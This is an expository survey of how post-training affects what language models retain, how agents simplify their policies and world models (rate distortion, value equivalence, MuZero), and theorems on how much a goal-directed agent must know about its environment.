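After pretraining a model, developers usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), to produce answers that people prefer, and to earn rewards (reinforcement learning). If this post-training made the model lose whatever information it didn't need for its new objectives, a chatbot might know less about the world than the pretrained model it came from.

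Measurements of whole models show no large loss of information. Conklin and colleagues found that post-training changed I(X;T) very little. It raised preference information in Llama models and in Gemma 3, but had no consistent effect in earlier Gemma models. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training and fell during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, their model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Its answers had become more reliable but less varied, though the model may still be able to produce the missing solutions with very low probability.

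Reinforcement learning seems to preserve a model's old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found this even when both methods did equally well on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after training, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, so among the many ways of solving a task it tends to find one close to what the model already does. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards examples from another source, however far they are from its own answers.

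*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, and explains why this is surprising. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes D(P‖Q), where P is the ideal distribution of answers and Q is the model's. This heavily penalizes a model for ruling out any answer in P, so the model should keep its probability spread widely. Reinforcement learning minimizes D(Q‖P), which lets the model concentrate on one kind of answer and abandon the rest. In simulations, supervised fine-tuning could forget less with a single bell curve, but reinforcement learning forgot less when the model started with several separate peaks, which is probably more like a language model.

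A language model may retain knowledge of an old task even when its performance on that task drops. In an experiment from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. After briefly retraining the model on half of the old data and testing it on the other half, the researchers concluded that most of the knowledge had survived.

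Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how this can happen. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose home towns and employers came from separate lists. Then they trained it on new people whose home towns and employers all came from B's list. Recall of facts about group A collapsed before the transformer had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the facts about group A never reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly.

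For each old fact, Palit and colleagues divided the change in the network's scores for the possible answers into two parts:

change = c + v

Here c is the average change for all of group A's facts of the same kind, such as home towns, and v is the rest of each fact's change. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Training had pushed all the answers towards the new list together, which hid the old facts without mixing up which person came from which town. The individual changes in v slowly accumulated and did erase facts.

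A similar pattern appears in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. After the model learned facts about invented people, its old knowledge collapsed and then largely came back. After it learned the makers of real products, the old knowledge never came back by itself. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old knowledge. This is strong evidence that the old facts were still in the model, though it comes from only one, fairly small model.

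Post-training can also change how a model uses information that it still represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared how well six pretrained models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or by AI. Laubrock measured this with d′, roughly the number of standard deviations separating the scores of the two kinds of text. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the model tended to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

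Linear decoders could distinguish the texts in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often close to chance or below it, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. Simple word counts separated the texts as well as the decoders did, so these results don't require the models to have a concept of AI authorship, but the information was available in the models and remained there after post-training.

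Laubrock then swapped internal activity between earlier and later versions of two models. From the middle layers onwards, swapping the activity at the question, which came after the text, transferred the change in answers, but swapping the activity at the text did not. So post-training had mainly changed how the models used their representation of the text when answering.

In another test, decoders could classify statements containing "not" as true or false almost perfectly, but several pretrained models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers, partly by changing how the lower layers represented the statement. This effect was strong in one of the four models that Laubrock traced.

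A small amount of training data can determine which information a model uses. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a pretrained model's fine-tuning data. The model then judged newspaper articles and textbook summaries better, but it tended to mistake human chat messages for AI writing and AI messages for human writing, because some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. The decoders' results for the texts themselves hardly changed.

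## How can an agent simplify its world model without acting worse?

An agent that acts for reward can ignore facts that don't affect its choices, whereas almost any fact about the world can help predict text. The agent can simplify its policy, so that its actions depend on fewer details of its situation. It can also simplify its world model, so that it has less to learn and store about what its actions do. A simple policy doesn't imply a simple model, or the reverse. For example, a commuter who takes the same train every day may know the whole timetable. The rules of Go fit on a page, but a good policy for playing it is very complicated.

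### Simplifying the policy

Let X be the state of the environment and A the agent's action. If the agent can afford only a limited I(X;A), which measures how much its action depends on the state, it faces the rate-distortion problem, with the action as the code and the lost reward as the distortion:

d(x,a) = (best reward available in x) − Q(x,a)

Here Q(x,a) is the expected reward for action a in state x. In the exponential solution, the best available reward contributes the same factor for every action, so the normalizing number Z(x) absorbs it. This leaves

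π(a|x) = p(a) exp(βQ(x,a)) / Z(x)

where π(a|x) is the policy and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. Without p(a), this is the softmax rule, a standard formula in reinforcement learning that favours better actions without always choosing the best one. The factor p(a) is what Futrell calls habit.

Suppose someone sees one of three pictures and earns a point for pressing the matching key. One picture appears 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. At β = 2.2, the optimal policy presses the right key 95% of the time for the common picture and 61% of the time for a rare one. When a rare picture appears, it presses the common picture's key 32% of the time and the remaining key 7% of the time, although both are equally wrong. The ordinary softmax rule with the same β is right 82% of the time for every picture and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong keys. Both policies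 earn 0.82 points on average, but the optimal policy uses 0.51 bits per picture and the softmax rule uses 0.61.

This way of describing decisions comes from economics. In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Christopher A. Sims (2003) assumed that actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity. (This is not the psychologist Sims who worked on generalization.) The limit works much like a cost of adjusting one's actions, which economists often assume to explain why prices respond slowly to news.

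The review *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the example of a manager who sets a price. Following every change in costs and demand would take constant attention, so the best policy often switches between a few prices, such as a regular price and a sale price, even though the manager could set any price. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay) derives the formula with p(a) as a generalization of the logit model, the economists' name for softmax. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and psychology later took up the idea, and some psychologists call it policy compression.

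In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested it on 200 people who pressed keys in response to pictures. When one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, people who made a mistake on a rare picture favoured the common picture's key over the other wrong key. The effect was small (0.25 standard deviations for one rare picture and 0.15 for the other). People also earned more reward than when all the pictures were equally common, while I(X;A) stayed about the same. Extra practice with the common picture could explain the higher reward, but not the preference for one wrong key over the other.

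In another task, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. People preferred the shared key, as the theory predicts. Pressing it every time would have earned the maximum reward without using any information about the picture, but I(X;A) fell by only 0.2 standard deviations compared with a task without a shared key. People therefore simplified their policies far less than they could have without losing reward.

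Time pressure had a larger effect. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one, I(X;A) fell by 0.5 standard deviations, and people wrongly pressed the most common key more often. People seem to rely more on habit when they take less time to read the situation.

In all these tasks, key presses did not affect which picture came next. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* also covers only such tasks, for simplicity. An agent whose actions change its later situation has to plan, and it needs a model to do that.

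### What planning requires from a model

Suppose a robot is either in a hall or at its charger. It earns 1 point for every minute at the charger, and it stays there once it arrives. From the hall, the action "move" takes it to the charger with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in the hall, as "wait" always does. A point next minute is worth 0.9 times as much as a point now.

A model consists of the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. To plan with it, the robot needs to know how much future reward each policy would bring from each state, which is the policy's value function. It can calculate this by starting with any guess v and repeatedly applying the Bellman update:

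B_π v(x) = Σ π(a|x) [ r(x,a) + γ Σ p(x′|x,a) v(x′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states x′. The reward for the action is r(x,a), and γ is the discount, here 0.9. The new value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the old guess.

The charger is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. If the robot always moves and its first guess for the hall is 0, one update raises the guess to 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. The next two updates give 8.50 and 8.73, and the guesses converge to the true value of 8.78.

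Now suppose the walls are lit red or blue, and the colour changes each minute with probability 0.3. A complete model has four states instead of two. But the colour affects neither the rewards nor the robot's movement, so if the robot's guess assigns the same value to a place in either colour, the model's predictions about colour don't affect the updates. The robot could use a model in which the walls never change colour, or leave colour out, and still find that it should move.

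*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans using only these policies and functions can use either model, so it may as well choose the simpler one.

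Whether the two models are equivalent depends on the choice of sets, because the models give different updates when v depends on colour. Suppose v assigns 5 to every state with red walls and 0 to every state with blue ones. From the red hall, the true model gives an update of 0.9 × 0.7 × 5 = 3.15, while the model with unchanging colours gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

They also differ for some policies. If the robot moves only when the walls are red, the blue hall is worth about 6.3 points, because the walls will probably change soon. In the model with unchanging colours, it is worth zero, because the robot would wait forever. Leaving out the colour is safe only while the robot considers policies that ignore it, but this restriction does no harm, because those policies include the best one.

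### When only the true model is left

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models. If a model must give the right update for all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies, or none does if the true model was not among the candidates.

If v is zero everywhere, the update equals the immediate reward, so a model with correct updates must have the correct rewards. If v is instead 1 in a single state x′ and 0 elsewhere, and the policy always chooses action a, the update is r(x,a) + γp(x′|x,a). Since the rewards are correct, the model must also have the correct probability of moving from x to x′ under a. This holds for every action and every state x′, so the updates determine the whole model.

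It takes surprisingly few policies and functions to do this. For an environment with n states and m actions whose rewards are already known, Grimm and colleagues show that the number of transition probabilities still free to vary is at most

n(nm − jk)

where j is the number of policies and k the number of functions, counting only those that are not combinations of the others. Before any requirements, the robot's model has 24 free numbers. If it must give correct updates for "always move" and "always wait" with two functions, at most 16 remain. With three functions at most 8 remain, and with four there are none.

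A good planner does not need a perfect model, because the theorem's condition is stricter than planning requires. Most functions of the state are not the value function of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that a model give the correct value function for each policy in the set. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set contains every policy, and planning with any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

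The set is large enough if it contains every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. Without more information about the environment, leaving out even one of these policies can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal one and the model could undervalue it.

A model with limited capacity may not achieve exact value equivalence, but aiming for it can still help. Grimm and colleagues collected data by acting at random and used it to fit two kinds of model, one to predict the next state and one to match Bellman updates. They then planned with each model and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The models fitted to Bellman updates generally led to better policies in a four-room maze, a game of catch and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The advantage was greatest when the models had the least capacity, as we would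 expect if predicting the next state uses up capacity on details that don't matter.

### A model trained only for planning

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the true rules of Go, chess and shogi to look ahead. MuZero learned its own model instead, yet it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play and outperformed earlier systems on a collection of Atari video games.

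As He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe it, MuZero consists of three learned functions:

1. A representation function turns what the agent observes into a list of numbers, the latent state.
2. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
3. A prediction function takes a latent state and outputs its value and the probabilities of choosing each action.

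MuZero picks a move by running a tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions in the latent states and devotes most of its simulations to the promising ones. It trains by running its model through the actions from a stretch of real experience and comparing three predictions with what happened. The predicted rewards should match the real ones, the predicted values should match the rewards that followed plus an estimate of later rewards, and the predicted action probabilities should match how often the search tried each action.

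This objective doesn't require the latent state to contain enough information to redraw the screen. If a cloud drifts across the background of a game without affecting the score, MuZero doesn't have to predict where it will go. The latent states don't have to follow the real ones closely either, and He and colleagues cite earlier work that found large differences between them.

Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, although MuZero's designers did not derive it from value equivalence. Lowering the loss far enough therefore forces the model towards equivalence for the policies it was trained on. Grimm and colleagues also used this connection to modify MuZero, which slightly improved its performance on Atari games.

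### Choosing what to learn

Value equivalence determines which models are good enough, but it doesn't determine what to do when even the simplest of them is too complicated to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, address this with rate-distortion theory. The agent doesn't know the rules of its environment, so the source X is the whole unknown environment, with probabilities given by the agent's current beliefs. The representation T is a simplified model of it. The distortion is

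d(x,t) = (largest difference between the Bellman updates of x and t)²

where the largest difference is taken over all states and over the chosen policies and functions. The rate I(X;T) is how many bits about the environment the simplified model contains. At D = 0, the simplified model has to be value equivalent, while a higher D allows it to leave out more.

An agent might play a thousand games at once, with each action affecting all of them. The first game is worth at most 1 point per step, the second at most 1/2, the third at most 1/3, and so on. An agent trying to learn the exact environment will keep exploring the last few hundred games even though they hardly affect its score. The rate-distortion code leaves them out, and nobody has to tell the agent in advance which games matter.

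Their algorithm, Value-equivalent Sampling for Reinforcement Learning, divides the agent's experience into episodes of fixed length. In each episode, the agent does the following:

1. Find the code that achieves the rate-distortion limit for its current beliefs and the chosen D.
2. Draw one possible environment at random from those beliefs.
3. Use the code to turn that environment into a simplified model.
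4. Work out the best policy for the simplified model and follow it for the whole episode.
5. Update its beliefs with what happened.

An older algorithm, posterior sampling, is the same except that it plans directly with the environment drawn in step 2. With both algorithms, the agent explores by trying different possibilities while it is unsure, but with the new one it stops seeking information that isn't used in the simplified model.

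The main theorem limits the expected regret, the total reward lost compared with optimal play. After K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it is at most

√(ΓK R(D)) + 2KH√D

The term √(ΓK R(D)) accounts for the reward lost while learning the simplified model, where R(D) is the model's rate in nats at the start. The factor Γ limits how much reward the agent may lose in an episode relative to the information it gains. The remaining term, 2KH√D, accounts for the reward lost by aiming for a simplified model, which continues even after the agent has learned that model perfectly.

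To see the trade-off, suppose each episode has 10 steps and Γ is 100. Learning an exactly value-equivalent model takes 10,000 nats. Learning a simplified model with D = 0.0001, which means an error of about 0.01 in a typical worst-case update, takes 100 nats. The table shows the upper bound on average regret per episode, out of a possible 10 points.

| Episodes | Exact model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
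| 10,000 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.21 |

After 10,000 episodes, the guarantee for the exact model is worthless because no agent can lose more than 10 points. The simplified model has the better guarantee until many millions of episodes have passed, when its permanent error makes its guarantee worse than the exact model's. An agent that has few episodes to learn a complex environment should therefore learn the simplified model. These guarantees are only upper limits, however, and the actual regret of either agent could be much smaller.

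The result assumes that Γ stays below some fixed number throughout learning, which Arumugam and Van Roy did not prove. They also leave open how to carry out step 1 in large environments. Finding the best code is already hard when the source is a small table, and here the source is every environment the agent considers possible.

They also consider a narrower distortion, which compares only how much each action is worth if the agent plays optimally afterwards. At D = 0, the simplified model depends on the environment only through these optimal action values, so two environments with the same values get the same code even if they look and behave quite differently. For environments with a finite list of states, the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states instead of the number itself. The agent learns faster because it gives up the ability to evaluate policies it won't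 follow.

Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, point out that policy compression describes only the behaviour a limited agent ends up with, whereas this approach also determines what the agent explores while learning. They suggest using it to study how people learn when they have too many options to try in the time available.

### How people simplify a maze

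People seem to leave things out of their models when they plan. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of crossing a living room. You may need to think about the coffee table if you are going to pull it out of the way, but you can ignore the couch unless you might back into it.

Their experiments used mazes with several blue obstacles. In the theory, a person picks a subset of the obstacles, plans a route as if the others did not exist, and then follows the plan in the real maze. The value of the simplified maze is

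(utility of the plan in the real maze) − (number of obstacles included)

Each step carries a penalty of 1, so including an obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than about one step. The penalty for a more detailed model counts obstacles instead of bits, but the principle is the same as in rate-distortion theory. An obstacle near the route can be irrelevant, while one far from it can matter because it blocks an apparent shortcut.

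In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their model of the maze. This was also true when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving and they had to plan the whole route in advance.

Awareness ratings are an indirect measure, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. They designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but essential for finding it. They then showed people two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. People remembered the important obstacles better than the irrelevant ones.

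Ho and colleagues tested whether planners remembered some obstacles better because they were more noticeable or because the planners had passed them. They recruited new participants who did not have to plan. One group looked at the same mazes for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and another followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The theory still helped predict the planners' memories after accounting for what these two groups remembered. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. People uncovered obstacles more often and looked at them for longer if they were relevant according to the theory.

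Ho and colleagues also compared the theory with ten other explanations, including several route-search methods that would make people notice some obstacles as a side effect. They put all the explanations into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. For each of nine measures, removing the theory worsened the fit the most or the second most. This is good evidence that people plan with a simplified scene, although other processes clearly contributed to what they remembered.

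The theory doesn't explain how people know what to ignore. Ho and colleagues calculated its predictions by trying every subset of the obstacles, which for seven obstacles means planning in 128 different mazes. Doing this mentally would take far more work than planning once in the full maze. The researchers say they are not proposing it as a mental process, and they leave how people find good simplifications to future research. People may use simple rules learned from earlier mazes. If so, they should sometimes ignore something important in an unusual maze.

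### When the goal or the policy changes

If the goal moves, a person can look at the maze again, but an agent that never learned about a feature can't recover it as easily.

Suppose the robot's owner now wants it to stay in the hall. If the robot has stored only the rule "go to the charger", it has to learn a new policy from experience. If it has a model of the two places without the colours, it can work out at once that it should wait. But if the owner starts rewarding it for being in the hall only when the walls are red, and at the charger when they are blue, this model is no longer enough, because it omits the colour. The complete model would still work, though it was more detailed than the original goal required.

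Adding even a few rewards can remove all room to simplify a model. Suppose a model has to give the correct values of "always move" and "always wait" for four different rewards, each of which pays 1 point in one of the robot's four states and nothing elsewhere. For each policy, these rewards produce four value functions, none of which is a combination of the others. Together they determine every transition probability, so only the true model qualifies. Proper value equivalence leaves room for simplification because it holds the reward fixed.

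A simplified model can also fail under a new policy when the reward stays the same. He et al. tested this on MuZero by training 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They measured how far the learned model's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions were from the rewards those actions would actually bring.

The model's predictions for the policy that generated its training data were very accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer stretches. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour. He and colleagues then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. Its predictions tended to be less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

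This matters most when an unfamiliar policy is better than the current one. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. If an agent can't use its model to identify a good policy, searching longer won't help. The errors were smaller in Breakout, possibly because He and colleagues looked only five steps ahead.

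He and colleagues then tested how useful the model was for planning. Normally, MuZero's learned action probabilities guide the search towards moves that the agent already favours. Without this guidance, the search did reasonably well in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same unguided search did much better with the true model. With the guidance restored, planning with the learned model improved on using those probabilities alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout it gave no improvement.

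To isolate the model, these planning tests replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random simulated play. The complete MuZero did better, and its planning clearly outperformed its first guesses in all three games. Still, the results suggest that the guidance both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model contributes to MuZero's success more by helping it learn good representations of values and actions than by letting it find new policies through planning.

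The theory of value equivalence guarantees good planning only if the model is right for every deterministic policy. MuZero trains on its own experience, which covers far fewer policies, so the failures are consistent with the theory. They don't show that a model trained to predict the screen would have done better, since any learned model can go wrong on unfamiliar data. He et al. think predicting observations may generalize better when data are scarce because it gives the model more to learn from, but they did not test this.

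The experiments also kept the original rewards throughout, so they don't measure how well MuZero would handle a new goal. Its reward predictions would certainly need retraining. Its latent states might too, depending on what information they contain. The work on image classifiers showed that a network can keep a lot of information that its training objective never required.

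## How much must an agent know about the world to reach its goals?

MuZero may store information that its goal does not require. Researchers have also studied how little an agent could know about its environment and still succeed. They start with a successful agent and ask what an outsider could learn about the environment from its policy alone. Any information in the policy must also be in the agent that carries it out.

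### A single goal

For one goal, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, found the exact amount. Their environment has n states and m actions, the agent always sees which state it is in, and its reward depends on the state. The source X is the whole environment, meaning the full list of transition probabilities. An observer starts out considering every possible environment equally likely and then learns the optimal policy, Π. The information gained is

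I(X;Π) = n log₂ m

bits, for any reward that differs between at least two states. The result is the same whether the agent discounts future rewards, adds them up over a fixed number of steps or averages them over unlimited time.

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy carries 20 bits. There are 40 state-action pairs, and each needs nine probabilities to describe where it leads, because the tenth follows from the others. That makes 360 free numbers, so the policy carries about 0.06 bits per number.

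The proof uses a symmetry between actions. The robot, rewarded for being at its charger, can move or wait both there and in the hall, so it has four possible policies. If "always move" is best in one environment, swapping the effects of the two actions gives an environment where "always wait" is best, because it now does what "always move" did. The swap pairs every environment where one of these policies is best with one where the other is, so the two are optimal equally often. Swapping the effects in only one of the two places extends this to the other policies, so each is optimal in a quarter of all environments. (Ties have probability zero because they require an exact coincidence between real numbers.) In general, n states and m actions give mⁿ policies, each optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

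A deterministic policy without memory picks one of m actions in each of n states, so it can carry at most n log₂ m bits of information. The optimal policy reaches this maximum because the right action in every state depends on the environment.

The 20-bit figure depends on the observer not knowing what the actions do. Harwood and colleagues show that the observer's starting beliefs need not be uniform, but those beliefs must be the same for every action. Someone who already suspects that "move" moves the robot would learn less. The proof also covers only optimal agents, so it doesn't establish how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

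Each of the 2 bits in the robot's policy shows which action is more likely to lead to the charger from one of the two places, but not how likely either action is to do so. The policy is the same whether moving from the hall succeeds 80% of the time and waiting never does, or moving succeeds 2% of the time and waiting 1%.

An observer doesn't necessarily learn more by seeing policies for more goals. If the owner rewards the robot for being in the hall instead, the optimal policy is the opposite one, so an observer who sees both policies still has only 2 bits of information. With ten states, different rewards can produce policies that reveal different information, but each policy adds at most 20 bits. Recording all 360 probabilities to two decimal places would take about 1,650 bits under the uniform prior, so the observer would need more than 80 policies.

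### What the good regulator theorem proves

The mathematics in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper is much weaker than its claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People still cite this claim as a proof that successful control requires a world model.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) considers a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. If the regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It could still choose randomly between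 responses that lead to that outcome, but the randomness would have no benefit, so the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way.

This is all the theorem means by a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the response could be the same in every state. If a closed window keeps a room at a constant temperature in any weather, then a regulator that always keeps the window closed counts as having a model of the weather. The regulator in the proof also observes the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to infer it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism that the theorem's definitions are loose and that its proof doesn't clearly establish the headline claim.

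A later version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), proves that an outside observer can always interpret a good regulator as having and updating beliefs about its environment. But the observer doesn't have to, and a simpler model might make more sense of the same behaviour.

### Remembering before knowing the task

Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a memory and a choice of later tasks. An agent first observes X and stores a summary T. It then learns which task it faces, and has to act using only the task and the summary. Let Y be the state of the system, which affects how well each action turns out. The summary has to be a model of Y under four conditions:

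1. The agent makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
2. Information arrives at different times, so the agent has to keep some of it until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
4. The possible tasks are varied enough. Whenever two observations lead to different beliefs about Y, at least one task calls for different actions.

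The summary is then equivalent to the Bayesian posterior p(y|x), the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states after observing X. The agent can encode the posterior in any form, so the two need not be identical, but each can be calculated from the other. The summary is again the minimal sufficient statistic.

The four types of mushroom, with illness probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, show why. Suppose the forager identifies a mushroom in the morning, writes a note, and decides in the evening whether to eat it. If falling ill is always ten times as bad as missing a safe meal, the forager needs to write down only whether the mushroom is of the harmless type, which takes 0.81 bits.

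Now suppose the forager learns only in the evening how bad an illness would be. It might be ten times as bad as a missed meal, equally bad, or a tenth as bad because the forager is starving. In the first case the forager must tell the harmless type from the 0.2 type, in the second 0.2 from 0.8, and in the third 0.8 from 1. The note must therefore identify the exact type, which takes 2 bits.

Three tasks were enough to force the forager to model the risk of illness completely, but it doesn't have to record anything else, such as a mushroom's smell, unless that affects the risk. The theorem gives a full description of Y, which contains only what the possible tasks depend on. Similarly, a perceptual system that serves changing goals needs a full description of what those goals may depend on, but doesn't need to represent anything else.

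The third condition is doubtful for trained networks, since ordinary training doesn't penalize them for using more information. The theorem also requires exactly optimal decisions. It concerns beliefs about the state of the system and doesn't show that the agent knows how its actions change that state, which a planner needs to know.

### Recovering a world model from bets

Richens and colleagues address the effects of actions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can reach any state from any other and always observes its current state. Instead of a reward, the agent receives a goal as an instruction. A goal consists of requirements that something be true now, at the next step or eventually. Requirements can form a sequence, whose length is the goal's depth, and a goal can offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either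 repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

They call an agent competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if it is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent at every goal up to that depth. From such an agent's choices, an observer can work out the probability of any transition in the environment:

1. Pick a state x, an action a and a possible next state x′.
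2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. Both require it to return to x and take action a a total of N times. The first succeeds if this leads to x′ at most r times, and the second if it leads to x′ more than r times.
3. Note which alternative the agent commits to with its first action.
4. Repeat this for different values of r, and find where the agent switches from one alternative to the other.

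Suppose the robot can now leave the charger as well as reach it, and moving from the hall still succeeds with probability 0.8. The table shows its options for ten attempts.

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | more than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | at most 8 |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | at most 9 |

The best robot switches at r = 8. An observer who sees this can conclude that moving succeeds between 74% and 84% of the time. With 100 attempts, the best robot would switch at r = 80, which narrows the range to 79.4% to 80.4%.

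An imperfect robot can make the wrong bet only when the two alternatives are close. With a failure rate of 0.1, its bet must be at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one, so it has to choose correctly in every row of the table. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could wrongly bet on "more than 8", but it would have to get the other three rows right, so the switching point would move by at most one.

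The theorem gives the largest possible error in the recovered probabilities:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability of the transition and p̂ is the observer's estimate. Each attempt adds two requirements to the goal, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. At that depth, with p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. With δ = 0.9 it could be 0.18. A depth of 901 would bring it back to 0.06, so even an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best one reveals an accurate model if its competence extends to long enough goals.

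That condition is hard to meet, because small errors compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 70 stages does only about half as well as possible over the whole sequence. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 1, any suboptimal agent without memory will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Agents without memory are at a disadvantage because they can't keep track of which steps they have completed. Even so, the result means that one should not read the error bound as if the depth of an agent's goals could grow forever while its failure rate stayed the same.

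Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke its assumptions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method therefore seems to work without a worst-case guarantee on the agent's performance, at least in a small environment.

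### Agents that look one step ahead

Depth matters because we can learn much less about the world from how an agent pursues immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its very next action, no procedure can use its policy to put a useful limit on a transition probability. To reach the charger in one step as often as possible, the robot only has to know which action is more likely to get it there, not the actual probability.

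This is compatible with the result that an optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits, which Harwood and colleagues proved even for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided that it might start in any state. The two theorems measure different things. Learning that moving works better than waiting gives an agent 1 bit of information, but the probability that moving works could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. So an agent with immediate goals knows something about its environment, though not enough to simulate it.

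Planning a sequence can require actual probabilities because the agent has to weigh several uncertain steps against an alternative. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found simpler goals that show this. Each goal can be met either by getting one result every time in a series of attempts or by never getting it in another series. Suppose a robot's attempts to move each succeed with probability p. If the robot prefers having to succeed seven times in a row to having to fail once, then p⁷ is greater than 1 − p. If it also prefers having to fail once to having to succeed eight times in a row, then p⁸ is less than 1 − p. These two choices alone put p between about 0.797 and 0.812.

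These goals involve only two possible sequences of successes and failures, whereas the counting goals combine a huge number. Cifuentes proved that the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n when the agent is optimal, and also when it is deterministic with a failure rate below one half. The whole environment can therefore be recovered from an agent much less general than the original theorem assumed.

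### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent, but modern agents often choose at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relates the randomness directly to performance. Suppose an agent has to bet for or against an event, and the better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

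δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For a bet that wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3, so regret is 0.75w. An agent that loses 7.5% of the achievable success must therefore bet the wrong way 10% of the time. We can infer almost nothing from regret when the event is close to a coin toss, since both bets are then about equally good.

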